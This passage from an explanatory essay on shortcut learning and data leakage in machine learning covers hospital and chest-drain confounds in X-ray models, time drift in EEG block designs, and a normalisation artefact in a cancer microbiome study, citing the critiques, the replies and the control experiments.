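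Simpler networks showed the same drop between sources. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the labels meant could not explain the drop.

These detectors probably did little direct damage. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, he and Janizek advised that in later projects every participating hospital should supply both positive and negative cases. Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. They found both in COVIDx, an early public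 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

### Labels from reports, and the chest drain

Large X-ray collections have another weakness. Their builders used software to extract diagnoses from the reports radiologists had already written, and hardly anyone has labelled the images by looking at them. The NIH software applies handwritten rules to the sentences of each report. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. That program counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore come from the labelling rather than the patients. If so, a network that recognised the hospital was partly predicting which program had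 produced the label.

A label mined from a report is a proxy label that records what the radiologist wrote, which depends on why the patient was having an X-ray. Collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, shows how this can go wrong. Air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Patients often have further X-rays with the drain in place, and those images are also labeled "pneumothorax".

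In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that 80% of the pneumothorax images in their NIH test set showed a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. They tested a well-known type of network whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without. Doctors most need to find the untreated patients, because a pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The overall AUC hid the network's weaker performance on these patients because most of the cases were already being treated.

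The discovery depended on a radiologist who looked through the network's mistakes and noticed how many of the missed cases had no drain. Because the dataset did not record drains, the team then had to annotate the pneumothorax images in the test set to show which had drains.

The drain remains a standard test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new mitigation method. The drain labels come partly from another network, because CheXpert, a large public dataset from Stanford, has no drain annotations. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on both medical images and text, and found a much smaller gap, with scores of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This may not mean that the shortcut has weakened, because they appear to have compared patients with drains only to other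 patients with drains. In that case, the drain could not have helped to separate the sick from the healthy. Their drain labels were also unreliable. When they inspected five images without pneumothorax, three labelled as having no drain clearly had one. Another public dataset included a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

### Hiding the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) found a way to look for shortcuts without guessing them in advance. In *Mask of Truth* they hid the part of the image a doctor would need and checked whether a network could still make the diagnosis. They trained networks on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, in five versions: the full image, only the lungs, everything except the lungs, and two in which a rectangle around the lungs replaced their exact outline.

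Even with the whole rectangle blacked out in both training and testing, the AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks must have used other information from the rest of the image.

This shows that the surroundings contain usable information, but an ordinary network might still not use it. Sourget and colleagues therefore took the networks trained on full images and tested them on images with the lungs removed and on images with only the lungs. The networks did better without the lungs for all five conditions studied. With only the lungs, they were close to guessing or worse for some conditions, including pneumonia.

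Some of these results have possible explanations other than spurious correlations. Fluid can collect just outside the outline of the lungs, and the heart lies between them, so a network may legitimately detect an effusion or an enlarged heart with the lungs hidden. A network trained on full images may also do badly on lungs cut out against a black background because it has never seen such images. The pneumonia results are harder to explain in these ways. As the researchers enlarged the mask, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until they had covered the entire image.

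The same test gave a more reassuring result on photographs of the eye, where the task was to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 on full images, 0.78 on the disc alone, and 0.58 or 0.44 with the disc hidden, depending on the shape of the mask. This is about what one would expect from a network that uses the disc.

However, Sourget and colleagues found that the size of the disc affected the predictions, although size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When they slightly enlarged the visible area for only one class of images, the network trained on discs separated the two classes perfectly. Hiding the disc could not have revealed this shortcut, because it lies inside the region the network is meant to use. Five experts labelled the eye photographs directly, whereas the PadChest labels came from reports, but the datasets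 differ in too many other ways to attribute the cleaner result to the labels.

### Fingerprints of identical scanners

Even scanners of the same model can introduce confounding. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied this in photoacoustic imaging, an emerging technique, in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. A photoacoustic scanner sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound they produce, which can show how much oxygen the blood carries. They compared four scanners of one model and found that each had its own pattern of noise, laser energy and sensor faults.

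They then took images of patients from two of the scanners and corrected the faults they knew about. The images looked much more alike, but a network could still tell the scanners apart with an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 from a patch of tissue three millimetres square, about 1% of the image, when given all the laser's wavelengths. Even after correction, the images were more strongly associated with the scanner than with the patient's health (0.189 versus 0.043 on a measure of statistical dependence).

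Next, Bender and colleagues trained networks to diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, and varied how closely illness was associated with the scanner. In one version the correlation had a magnitude of 0.5, which, with groups of equal size, means that three-quarters of the patients on one scanner were ill and a quarter on the other. This network did well on test patients with the same or a stronger imbalance, and its score fell steadily as the imbalance weakened or reversed. When the scanner and the disease matched perfectly in training, the network based its diagnosis entirely on the scanner.

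When scanner and label were uncorrelated in the training data, the network did about equally well on both machines. The scanners' fingerprints were still in the images, but they no longer predicted the label. Balancing the patients across scanners therefore worked, whereas correcting the images had not removed the fingerprints. Researchers have to plan for this balancing before they collect the data, and they need to know which scanner produced each image.

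### What a second hospital can show

Testing a model at another hospital reveals shortcuts that don't hold there, such as a local style of text marker or a local disease rate. Zech and DeGrave and their colleagues found their networks' shortcuts this way. The test is much less effective at revealing shortcuts based on practices that hospitals share, such as treating collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues warned that a model relying on such practices might generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

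Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with numbers in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. They trained networks on CheXpert images and tested them on images from both CheXpert and NIH. In both datasets, software had extracted the labels from reports. Each test used 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain.

| Pneumothorax images in the test | AUC on CheXpert | AUC at NIH |
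|---|---|---|
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Suppose a developer had measured an AUC of 0.810 at their own hospital and then tested the model at NIH only on cases with drains. The AUC of 0.811 would have looked like perfect transfer, even though it was only 0.655 for untreated patients there. If 80% of the cases had drains, as in the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, the AUC would have been about 0.78, and the developer might have attributed the drop to ordinary differences between hospitals.

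A shared labelling method further weakens such a test. A treated patient's lung may have fully re-expanded, but the report still mentions the pneumothorax because it was the reason for the X-ray, and the software records the disease as present. A model that predicts pneumothorax from the drain is wrong about this patient, but its prediction matches the label. If the second hospital uses similar software on similar reports, the same error counts as a success there too, and adding more such hospitals would only make the model look more reliable. To detect the error, someone has to establish the diagnosis another way, for instance by having experts examine the images.

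If an outside hospital labels its X-rays differently, a model's score there may fall because the label means something different. Zech and colleagues point out that the score could also rise if the model was trained on noisy labels and a doctor at the outside hospital has picked clear examples. An average over the new patients can hide a group for whom the model does badly, as the OODSelect study found for models moved between hospitals.

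A shortcut can persist across hospitals. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied networks that mark where it is safe to cut during gallbladder operations. Their images came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, but competent surgeons everywhere keep their instruments in the safe area, so the position of the instruments predicts the answer. A network that learns this could mark an area as safe because an inexperienced surgeon has put a scalpel there. To test for this, they compared video frames that were nearly identical except for the position of the instruments, and found that the marked areas often moved when they should have stayed the same. Pasting instruments at random positions into the training images made the predictions more consistent, by 4 percentage points on average.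 The comparison needed no correct answers for the frames, but it measured only consistency, so it could not detect a network that made the same mistake in every frame.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so a difference in infection rates between men and women could raise a detector's score both at the hospitals it was trained on and at new ones. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) report in *ShortKit-ML* that they found traces of sex, age and race inside models applied to X-rays from each of two institutions. The evidence is fairly weak, because three of their 13 detection methods report traces even in data that contains none, and only two to five of the other ten found traces here. A trace inside a model also does not prove that the model uses it for diagnosis.

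### When the hospital is relevant

Using such information is not always a mistake. DeGrave told the Allen School that a network that classified a patient as elderly, and therefore more likely to have COVID-19, would be using a shortcut that was "not wrong per se". Doctors also use such information. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that an X-ray alone cannot establish pneumonia, and that radiologists interpret it together with the patient's history and symptoms.

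Probability theory supports this. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the recorded rates are right, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the image are about 0.52 to 1 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 to 1 at NIH. Seeing the shadow multiplies both odds by ten, which gives a probability of 84% at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH. A model that gave patients with this shadow the same probability at both hospitals would be wrong for at least one hospital.

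This is a good argument for using the hospital's disease rate, but a weaker one for letting a network infer it from a metal token. The rate may partly reflect how the X-rays were labelled, as it probably did at Mount Sinai, and it can change while the token stays the same. A doctor who already knows that the patient is old and severely ill may count those facts twice, in their own judgement and in the network's score. Entering the patient's age or the hospital's rate as a separate input is safer because people can see and correct it. Developers can also report how well a model performs using this information alone, as Sourget and colleagues did, so that readers know how much the image adds.

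Relying on the chest drain is harder to defend on these grounds. A drain is good evidence that a doctor has already found a collapsed lung, but patients who arrive at an emergency department with an undiagnosed collapsed lung do not have a drain yet. Zech and colleagues warned that a model relying on drains might miss the condition in these patients.

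## Brain recordings that reveal the time of day

Recordings of brain activity can reveal when they were made, just as medical images can reveal where they were taken. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes to measure small voltages on the scalp. Part of the signal comes from the brain's response to what the person sees, but the voltages also drift with changes in the skin, electrode contact, posture and alertness. Two pieces of a recording from the same half-minute therefore tend to resemble each other more than two pieces ten minutes apart. If an experimenter shows every picture of a dog in one half-minute and every picture of a piano in another, a network can tell dogs from pianos by recognising which half-minute a recording came from.

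### Forty kinds of object

Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, reported that a network could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Its accuracy was about 83%, where guessing would give 2.5%. The best earlier result they knew of was 29% on 12 kinds of object. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers took 50 photographs of each of 40 classes from ImageNet, 2,000 in all.
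2. Six people looked at every photograph once, for half a second, while 128 electrodes recorded their EEG.
3. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in a row, in a block of 25 seconds. A black screen followed for 10 seconds, and then the next class began.
4. After every ten classes, the person could rest.
5. The researchers cut the recordings into pieces, one per photograph, and used 80% of the photographs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

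All 50 photographs of a class were shown in a single 25-second block, and about 40 of them were in the training set. A typical test photograph therefore appeared directly before or after a training photograph with the same label. A network that recognised the block would give the right class even if the recording contained no trace of the picture. Time since the start was a hidden state that completely determined the class, much as the source of an X-ray determined the diagnosis in the COVID-19 data.

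### The rerun with the classes mixed

In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues at Purdue University tested this explanation in several ways, starting with the original data. The brain takes hundreds of milliseconds to process a picture, so they gave the network a single millisecond from a random moment in each half-second. In the first version of the critique, *Training on the test set?* (2018), the original type of network still reached 92.9% accuracy, about the same as with the longer recordings. Whatever it was using therefore hardly changed while the picture was on the screen.

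They then filtered out the slow changes in the signal. The 2017 paper described such a filter, but its authors told Li and colleagues by email that this was a misprint and that they had not applied it. Removing frequencies below 5, 10 or 14 cycles per second reduced accuracy on the original data from about 93% to between 30% and 32%, so most of the network's success had depended on slow drift. The filtering did not explain the remaining 30%.

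Li and colleagues then made their own recordings of six people, once with the original blocks and once with the 40 classes randomly mixed. They also gave the mixed recordings a set of deliberately wrong labels, in which all 50 unrelated pictures in a block shared one label. The table shows the average accuracy of their best network on filtered data.

| Order of the pictures | What the network had to predict | Accuracy |
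|---|---|---|
| One class per block | The class | 53.4% |
| Classes mixed | The class | About 2.5% (chance) |
| Classes mixed | The block | 53.3% |

The network identified a block of unrelated pictures as accurately as it had identified a block of pandas. Without the filter, it identified the mixed blocks almost perfectly but still could not identify the class.

Some participants completed the block version twice, so Li and colleagues could train on one run and test on the other. When both runs showed the classes in the same order, accuracy on the unfiltered signal fell steeply but stayed above chance. Accuracy fell to chance when they filtered the signal or when the order differed between runs.

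The 2017 paper also described an image classifier "driven by brain signals", which learned to turn photographs into the codes the EEG network had produced. Li and colleagues replaced those codes with random numbers that were similar for pictures of the same class. The new classifier worked as well or better, so the brain data had contributed nothing beyond the class labels.

### The original authors' reply

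Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*. They conceded that slow drift had inflated the 83%. After filtering, the original network reached 21.8% at best, but their newer network reached 48.8% using only activity between 55 and 95 cycles per second. They considered this band too fast to be affected by slow drift.

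They argued further that if drift identified the class, a network trained on the blocks should assign the black screens between them to the class just before or just after. Four networks did so for 3.8% to 9.1% of the black-screen pieces, where chance was 5%. They also made a mixed recording of their own. In the main test, four networks identified the block in at most 11.4% of cases, where chance was 2.5%. The figure was 19.6% with the critics' filter and type of network, trained separately for each person, still far below the 53.3% that Li and colleagues had found. The four networks could not identify the true class, scoring between 2.1% and 3.0%.

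Palazzo and colleagues blamed the critics' method for the difference. The Purdue participants had watched for over 23 minutes with no reported break, and people's attention wanders much sooner than that. An inattentive person's EEG would contain little response to the pictures and a lot of drift. Li and colleagues had also trained a separate network for each person, which could exploit that person's drift, whereas the original study had pooled data from all six of its participants. They also had not tracked participants' eyes to check that they were looking.

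According to the reply, mixing the classes might itself weaken the signal, because the brain may still be processing one picture when the next appears. A person who sees 50 dogs in a row, however, will almost certainly think of dogs. In this view, the block design is better for detecting responses because it produces the clearest ones.

### How far the evidence goes

The black-screen test is weaker than it looks because a network trained only on recordings of people looking at photographs may respond unpredictably when the screen goes black, even if the drift continues. The network must also classify recordings made up to ten seconds outside a block, whereas the test photographs were shown among training photographs from the same block.

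The argument about long sessions has some support, since drift has more time to build up in a longer recording. Palazzo and colleagues compared recordings of about 4, 11, 23 and 28 minutes and found that the effect of drift grew with length. But the two shorter recordings came from their laboratory and the two longer ones from Purdue, so session length was confounded with the equipment and the people. Pooling did not consistently help. In their own mixed recordings, it made three networks worse at identifying the block and the other two better.

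Their best evidence is a comparison within their own laboratory. With pooled data, their newer network identified the class in 40.5% of cases when each class had its own block. When the classes were mixed, it identified the block in only 15.8% of cases, so drift may explain only part of the 40.5%. However, the mixed recording was made separately, so its drift may have differed, and it had half as many pictures for the network to learn from.

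The claim that fast activity is safe from drift did not hold up well. A rhythm of 70 cycles per second can grow stronger and weaker over several minutes, and a filter that keeps the rhythm also keeps those changes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, found that a network could exploit drift in every frequency band they tested.

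As a negative control, they also put EEG caps on ten watermelons, which have no response to decode. They recorded each for over an hour and cut the recordings into 40 blocks, as if the watermelons had been watching the 2017 photographs. A simple network identified the "class" correctly 88.8% of the time. The same procedure gave 69.8% accuracy on EEG from people who had been listening to speech and had seen none of the photographs. An image generator trained on the watermelon data produced pictures of the right kind of object far more often than chance.

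The watermelon recordings prove that the block design can produce an accuracy above 80% with no brain involved. They cannot show how much of the original 83% came from drift, because that depends on the people and equipment in the original laboratory. Reanalyzing the 2017 data cannot determine this within a single person either, because each class was recorded in a single block that contained no other class.

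### A thousand pictures per class

If mixing the classes leaves a weak signal, more data should help to find it. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021) showed one man 40,000 photographs in random order, 1,000 from each of 40 classes. This took ten sessions of about six hours each, spread over half a year.

The design answered some of the complaints in the reply. Each picture stayed on the screen for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, which gave the brain more time to finish with one picture before the next. The researchers also checked each of the 100 runs for the characteristic voltage change that follows an image, and found it every time. The voltage change does not prove that the man was thinking about the objects, and each run still lasted 20 minutes.

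The best of eight methods reached 7.0% accuracy, almost three times the 2.5% expected by chance, and two others reached about 5%. The type of network used in the 2017 paper scored 2.2%, and the newer one from the reply scored 2.5%. Telling only two classes apart was easier. Accuracy reached 70.8% for one pair, but the researchers had picked that pair from 780 because it scored highest. Accuracy stopped improving after about half the data was used.

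The recordings did contain some information about the pictures, though far less than the block experiments had suggested. Ahmed and colleagues called the task infeasible with the standard methods of the time. Researchers have since made progress with other designs, often by averaging many responses to the same picture. *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* (2026) notes that the usual benchmark averages 80 repetitions. It also supports part of the reply, because it finds that when pictures are shown in quick succession, one stretch of EEG contains decodable traces of five different pictures. Modelling this overlap improved accuracy on single presentations, which suggests that better analysis can reduce the problem.

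### Randomising the order

The labels in these experiments are almost certainly correct, since a computer recorded which photograph was on the screen. But there is no independent record of whether a given half-second of EEG contains a response to a panda, how strong the response is, or whether the person was daydreaming. Eye tracking shows where someone looked but not what they thought. When a network correctly answers "panda", we can't tell from the answer alone whether it used the brain's response or the drift in the signal.

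Random order gets round this problem by making the drift useless. Suppose a network could read the time since the start perfectly and knew nothing else. Its best strategy would be to name the most probable class at each moment. If there are $N$ moments, its expected accuracy is

$$A_{\text{clock}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ \max_{c}\ P(\text{class } c \text{ at moment } t)$$

In the block design, one class has probability 1 at each moment, so $A_{\text{clock}}$ is 100%. When the classes are randomly mixed in equal numbers, each has probability 1/40 at every moment, and $A_{\text{clock}}$ falls to 2.5%. To calculate $A_{\text{clock}}$, the experimenter only has to control the order of the pictures, and doesn't need to describe the drift or know the true brain response.

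A score reliably above 2.5% must then come from something other than the time of recording. A score at chance is harder to interpret, because the recording may contain no usable response, the method may be unable to find one, or, as Palazzo and colleagues argued, mixing the classes may have weakened the response.

Testing on a second recording session does not solve the problem if both sessions present the classes in the same order. Ahmed and colleagues describe a study that trained and tested on two such sessions, so the time since the start still predicted the class. Researchers also have to randomize the order before recording. Shuffling the pieces of the recording afterwards, when dividing them into training and test sets, spreads each block over both sets and causes the leakage.

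Some experiments cannot change condition every half-second. In studies of auditory attention, a person may listen to the speaker on the left for a whole trial lasting minutes, while a network predicts which side they are attending to. *CoupleFlow* (2026) reports that recognising the trial inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points. If each condition occurs in several trials, researchers can hold out whole trials for testing. Xu and colleagues tested this on watermelon recordings divided as in a four-class emotion experiment. Accuracy was 88.7% when pieces of the same stretch appeared in both training and test sets, and 24.7%, about chance, when each stretch appeared in only one set. Researchers cannot hold out whole blocks within one person's recordings in the 2017 data, because leaving out a block would leave out an entire class.

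### When the same picture appears twice

Showing pictures in random order keeps the time of recording from revealing their category, but the pictures themselves can still leak information. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a widely used dataset in which ten people saw 72 photographs from six categories, each photograph 72 times. Researchers usually divided the recordings at random, so responses to the same photograph appeared in both the training and the test set. A network could learn the response to one particular face and be scored as if it had learned to recognise faces in general.

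Kilgallen and colleagues found 19 papers that used the dataset for this task, 18 of which had tested their models this way. To measure the effect, they trained each model once and tested it separately on new responses to familiar photographs and on responses to unfamiliar photographs. They estimate that the published approach overstated accuracy by 4.46 to 7.42%. This is much less than the effect of the block design, but large enough to change which method looks best. The models with the highest scores also had the largest overestimates, and the improvements that six later papers had reported over the original study appeared to vanish.

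They then sorted the photographs into meaningless categories. The models could "decode" these as well, by learning which photographs belonged to which group. Kilgallen and colleagues point out that one could use the same procedure to claim evidence for extrasensory perception.

The remedy is to test the model on photographs that were not used in training, with each photograph serving as a test case once. Like random order, this requires no knowledge of the brain's true response. However, it leaves the model fewer different photographs to learn from. The practice is spreading. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026), which cites the block-design critique, tests whether a model can retrieve kinds of object that were absent from its training data.

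### Handwriting

The same problems have reappeared in attempts to help paralysed people write by thought. Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier studies of handwriting and EEG in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*. In one study, which had apparently recorded each letter in its own block, the network mostly confused letters that are adjacent in the alphabet, such as f and g, and that were therefore probably recorded close together in time. It confused them even where the hand movements differ.

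Another study had reported 94% accuracy in a ten-way classification of the characters in "HELLO, WORLD!". Participants wrote each character in its own box on a tablet, and their eyes moved along the row. Ravishankar and colleagues reached 85.6% accuracy using only the part of the signal that reflected horizontal eye movement. They also trained a network on the L's in the first word and tested it on the L in the second. It did no better than chance, even though the hand movement was the same. Shuffling the order of the characters would not have fixed this, because each character would still have had its own place on the tablet.

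For a new dataset, they showed four participants the letters L, V, O and W in a pseudo-random order. Each letter disappeared about half a second before the participant began to write, and participants kept their eyes on a screen instead of the pen. When the start time of each movement was known, the best network identified 41.3% of the letters, where chance was 25%. Accuracy was 32.4% without this information and about 29% for letters that participants only imagined writing.

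Ravishankar and colleagues warn that cleaning the data afterwards is not an effective substitute for such a design, because a classifier will almost always find some trace of the confounder that the cleaning missed. Bender and colleagues likewise found that identifying traces of their photoacoustic scanners remained after correction.

### Imagined speech

Even the label is uncertain in imagined speech, because nobody can check whether participants imagined the word they were asked to. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) reanalysed three public datasets, strictly separating training and test data.

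In one experiment, participants imagined saying seven short speech sounds and four whole words. A model seemed able to detect whether a prompt contained the vowel "ee", even for prompts absent from its training data. Its average accuracy was 58.8%, where chance was 50%, and 12 of the 14 participants were above the threshold for significance. But all four prompts with the vowel were short sounds, while four of the seven without it were words, and words were easy to tell from sounds (83.7% accuracy). When Adeika and Osuagwu repeated the test using only the short sounds, average accuracy fell to 51.2%, and only 4 participants were above the threshold. The smaller test was less sensitive, but average accuracy had also fallen almost to chance.

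More promisingly, a model distinguished imagined speech from rest in people it had not been trained on, with about 61 to 65% accuracy. Rest came first in every trial, so elapsed time was a possible confounder, and here the experimenters could not shuffle the order. Adeika and Osuagwu instead compared periods that were closer together or further apart, and attributed roughly a quarter of the effect to time and drift.

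They then applied the model to the two seconds before imagery began, while participants took in the prompt and prepared to say it. It labelled 66.3% of these periods as imagery, compared with 61.4% of the actual imagery periods and 39.4% of the rest periods. The model had apparently learned to detect that a prompt had appeared, which a test with only rest and imagery would not have revealed.

When Adeika and Osuagwu trained a model on one person's imagined words or phrases and tested it on another's, none of the 482 combinations was reliably above chance. Results within individuals were clearer in one dataset, where a simple model identified which of five phrases a person was imagining 31.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. All 15 participants were above the threshold. Adeika and Osuagwu still did not count this as evidence of imagined speech, because accuracy was highest at the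 frequencies where muscle activity most affects EEG. Participants may have tensed their faces or throats slightly differently for each phrase. There is no independent record of what they silently said, so accuracy alone cannot rule this out.

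## Cancer microbes created by data processing

Drift enters a brain recording while the data is being collected, but software can also add clues about the label later, when researchers clean the data. This is a form of leakage, in which the model receives information about the label that would be absent in real use. It appears to have happened in a prominent cancer study, and critics published the problem three years later.

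### Microbes in 33 kinds of cancer

A few cancers have a well-known link to a microbe, such as cervical cancer to human papillomavirus. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova, Zhu and colleagues, Nature, 2020) reported that nearly every type of cancer has its own mix of microbes, and that traces of this mix in the blood might be used to diagnose it.

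Their main data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large collection of sequenced tumours that other researchers had built to study human genes. The analysis went roughly as follows:

1. TCGA's laboratories had broken up the DNA or RNA in each sample, read the fragments (called reads) and matched them to the human genome.
2. Poore and colleagues took the reads that had not matched, 7.2% of the total.
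3. A program called Kraken compared these reads with 59,974 microbial genomes. This gave a count for each of 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in each sample.
4. They normalised the counts, adjusting them to remove differences between the eight centres that had done the sequencing.
5. For each cancer type, they trained a classifier to tell it from all the others.

After quality control, they had 17,625 samples from 33 cancer types and found a distinctive signature in 32 of the types. Most of the classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate.

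Those accuracies are less impressive than they sound, for the same reason that average accuracy was misleading on Waterbirds. Only 79 of the samples came from patients with adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, so a classifier that always predicted "not this cancer" would be 99.6% accurate. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, checked the published results for the most strictly cleaned version of the data. Only five of the 33 classifiers were significantly more accurate than always giving the same answer. Some classifiers still identified rare cancers remarkably well, which needed an explanation.

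### Human DNA under bacterial names

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found two errors. The first was in the counts. Many of the reads left over in step 2 were still human, because matching reads to the human genome is imperfect. When they compared the leftover reads from 1,255 samples with a newer, more complete human genome, they found another 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample, depending on the type of cancer.

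These reads then went to a database that did not include the human genome. It did include many draft genomes of bacteria, which scientists have assembled only in pieces, and some of those pieces are really human DNA that got into the sample and received the wrong name. A human read could match such a piece and count as a bacterium. Gihawi and colleagues recounted 156 bladder cancer samples with a database that contained the human genome and only finished bacterial ones. The three most common genera nearly disappeared:

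| Genus | Average reads per sample, 2020 data | Average reads per sample, recount |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

To confirm the cause, they took one bladder tumour and compared its leftover reads with every *Streptococcus* genome available in 2016, including drafts. About 1.43 million pairs of reads matched, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. When they added the human genome to the database, matches fell to 10,792.

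This error makes the names and quantities of the microbes wrong, but it does not obviously explain how the classifiers distinguished so many cancers. Every tumour contains human DNA, and the blog post *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023) doubts that miscounted human reads could separate them. These reads might have helped a little. In a later dataset, for instance, the number of reads that matched no genome depended strongly on the patient's sex, probably because of the Y chromosome, and some cancers occur in only one sex. The second error is a more likely explanation for the classifiers' results.

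### A virus of shrimps

In the most strictly cleaned data, *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect crustaceans, was by far the most important feature for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma. Yet only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from it, and that sample contained two.

All 79 adrenocortical samples had a raw count of zero. After normalisation, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the collection had a value that low. Gihawi and colleagues calculated that a classifier that labels a sample as adrenocortical carcinoma whenever its value is at or below this number finds 90% of the adrenocortical samples and wrongly includes about 0.4% of the others. Of the 148 samples it picks out, 48% have the disease, compared with 0.4% of the collection.

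Normalisation also created a difference between tumours and normal tissue in the head and neck data. None of the 906 samples contained any reads from the genus *Mulikevirus*, but after normalisation the 70 samples of normal tissue had lower values than nearly all of the 693 tumours.

How can a column of zeros come to identify a cancer? The normalisation had two steps. A tool called Voom first put the counts on a logarithmic scale, which turns zeros into other numbers because zero has no logarithm. A second tool then estimated the effect of technical conditions, such as the sequencing centre and the hospital, and subtracted it. In simplified form, the value for genus $g$ in sample $i$ became

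$$z_{ig} = v_{ig} - c_g(\text{centre of } i) - h_g(\text{hospital of } i)$$

where $v_{ig}$ is the value on the logarithmic scale and $c_g$ and $h_g$ are the estimated effects. If a virus is absent from every sample, there is no real effect to subtract. But if the estimates are not exactly zero, the subtraction writes the sample's origin into $z_{ig}$. Cancer types were unevenly spread over the centres and hospitals, so a sample's origin says a lot about its label.

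This is close to the explanation that Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer give, though the critics never established exactly where the normalisation went wrong. The differences it produced were often tiny. In an early reply, the original team argued that a difference of 0.006 in the *Hepandensovirus* values was not significant. But the classifiers were built from decision trees, which split data by whether a value is above or below a threshold, so a gap of 0.006 is as useful to them as a gap of 6.

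### The all-zero control

Because a few odd viruses might have been isolated accidents, Gihawi and colleagues designed a negative control for the whole procedure. They took genera that appeared in fewer than 50 samples and dropped every sample in which any of them appeared. This left a table of 16,567 samples and 170 genera in which every raw count was zero. No method can use such a table to tell cancers apart, since all its rows are identical.

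They then replaced each zero with the value that the 2020 normalisation had given it. The most strictly cleaned data contained 66 of these genera, and 12,803 of the samples were primary tumours. They ran the original team's code on this table for 32 cancer types. Although the classifiers had no reads from the microbes they were using, their median sensitivity (the share of tumours of the target type that a classifier finds) was 0.94, and their median specificity (the share of other tumours it correctly rejects) was 0.90. For 14 of the 32 types, the classifier's AUC equalled or exceeded the published one.

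The main objection comes from Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*. Both had worked on the original team's defence. They point out that the table the classifiers received was not really free of information, because a normalised zero can legitimately depend on the rest of the sample. Their example is a common transformation called the centred log ratio,

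$$\text{clr}(x) = \ln\frac{x + \varepsilon}{G}$$

where $x$ is a microbe's share of the sample, $\varepsilon$ is a small number that avoids the logarithm of zero, and $G$ is the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample. In their simulation $\varepsilon$ was one in a million, and $G$ was typically 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other. An absent microbe therefore got a value of about −9.8 in the first group and −6.8 in the second. The two groups separate perfectly, but nothing has leaked, because the formula uses only the sample's own counts.

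Austin and Korem applied this transformation to four genera that the critics had singled out, and all except *Mulikevirus* became associated with the cancer in question. They also found that one of these three, *Nitrospira*, already differed in the raw data, which the critics had denied.

Austin and Korem's argument is correct in general, so the all-zero control cannot by itself prove that the normalisation leaked the label. The argument is less convincing as an explanation of the 2020 results. The centred log ratio would give 71 tumours the same value to nine decimal places only if their geometric means were practically identical. The critics had also found that the other counts in each sample were mostly human DNA, so a real difference in those counts might not be a difference in microbes. Austin and Korem say that they have neither ruled out leakage nor validated the 2020 findings. Whether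 or not the label leaked, the control showed that high scores were not evidence for the particular microbes the classifiers relied on.

### The original team's defence

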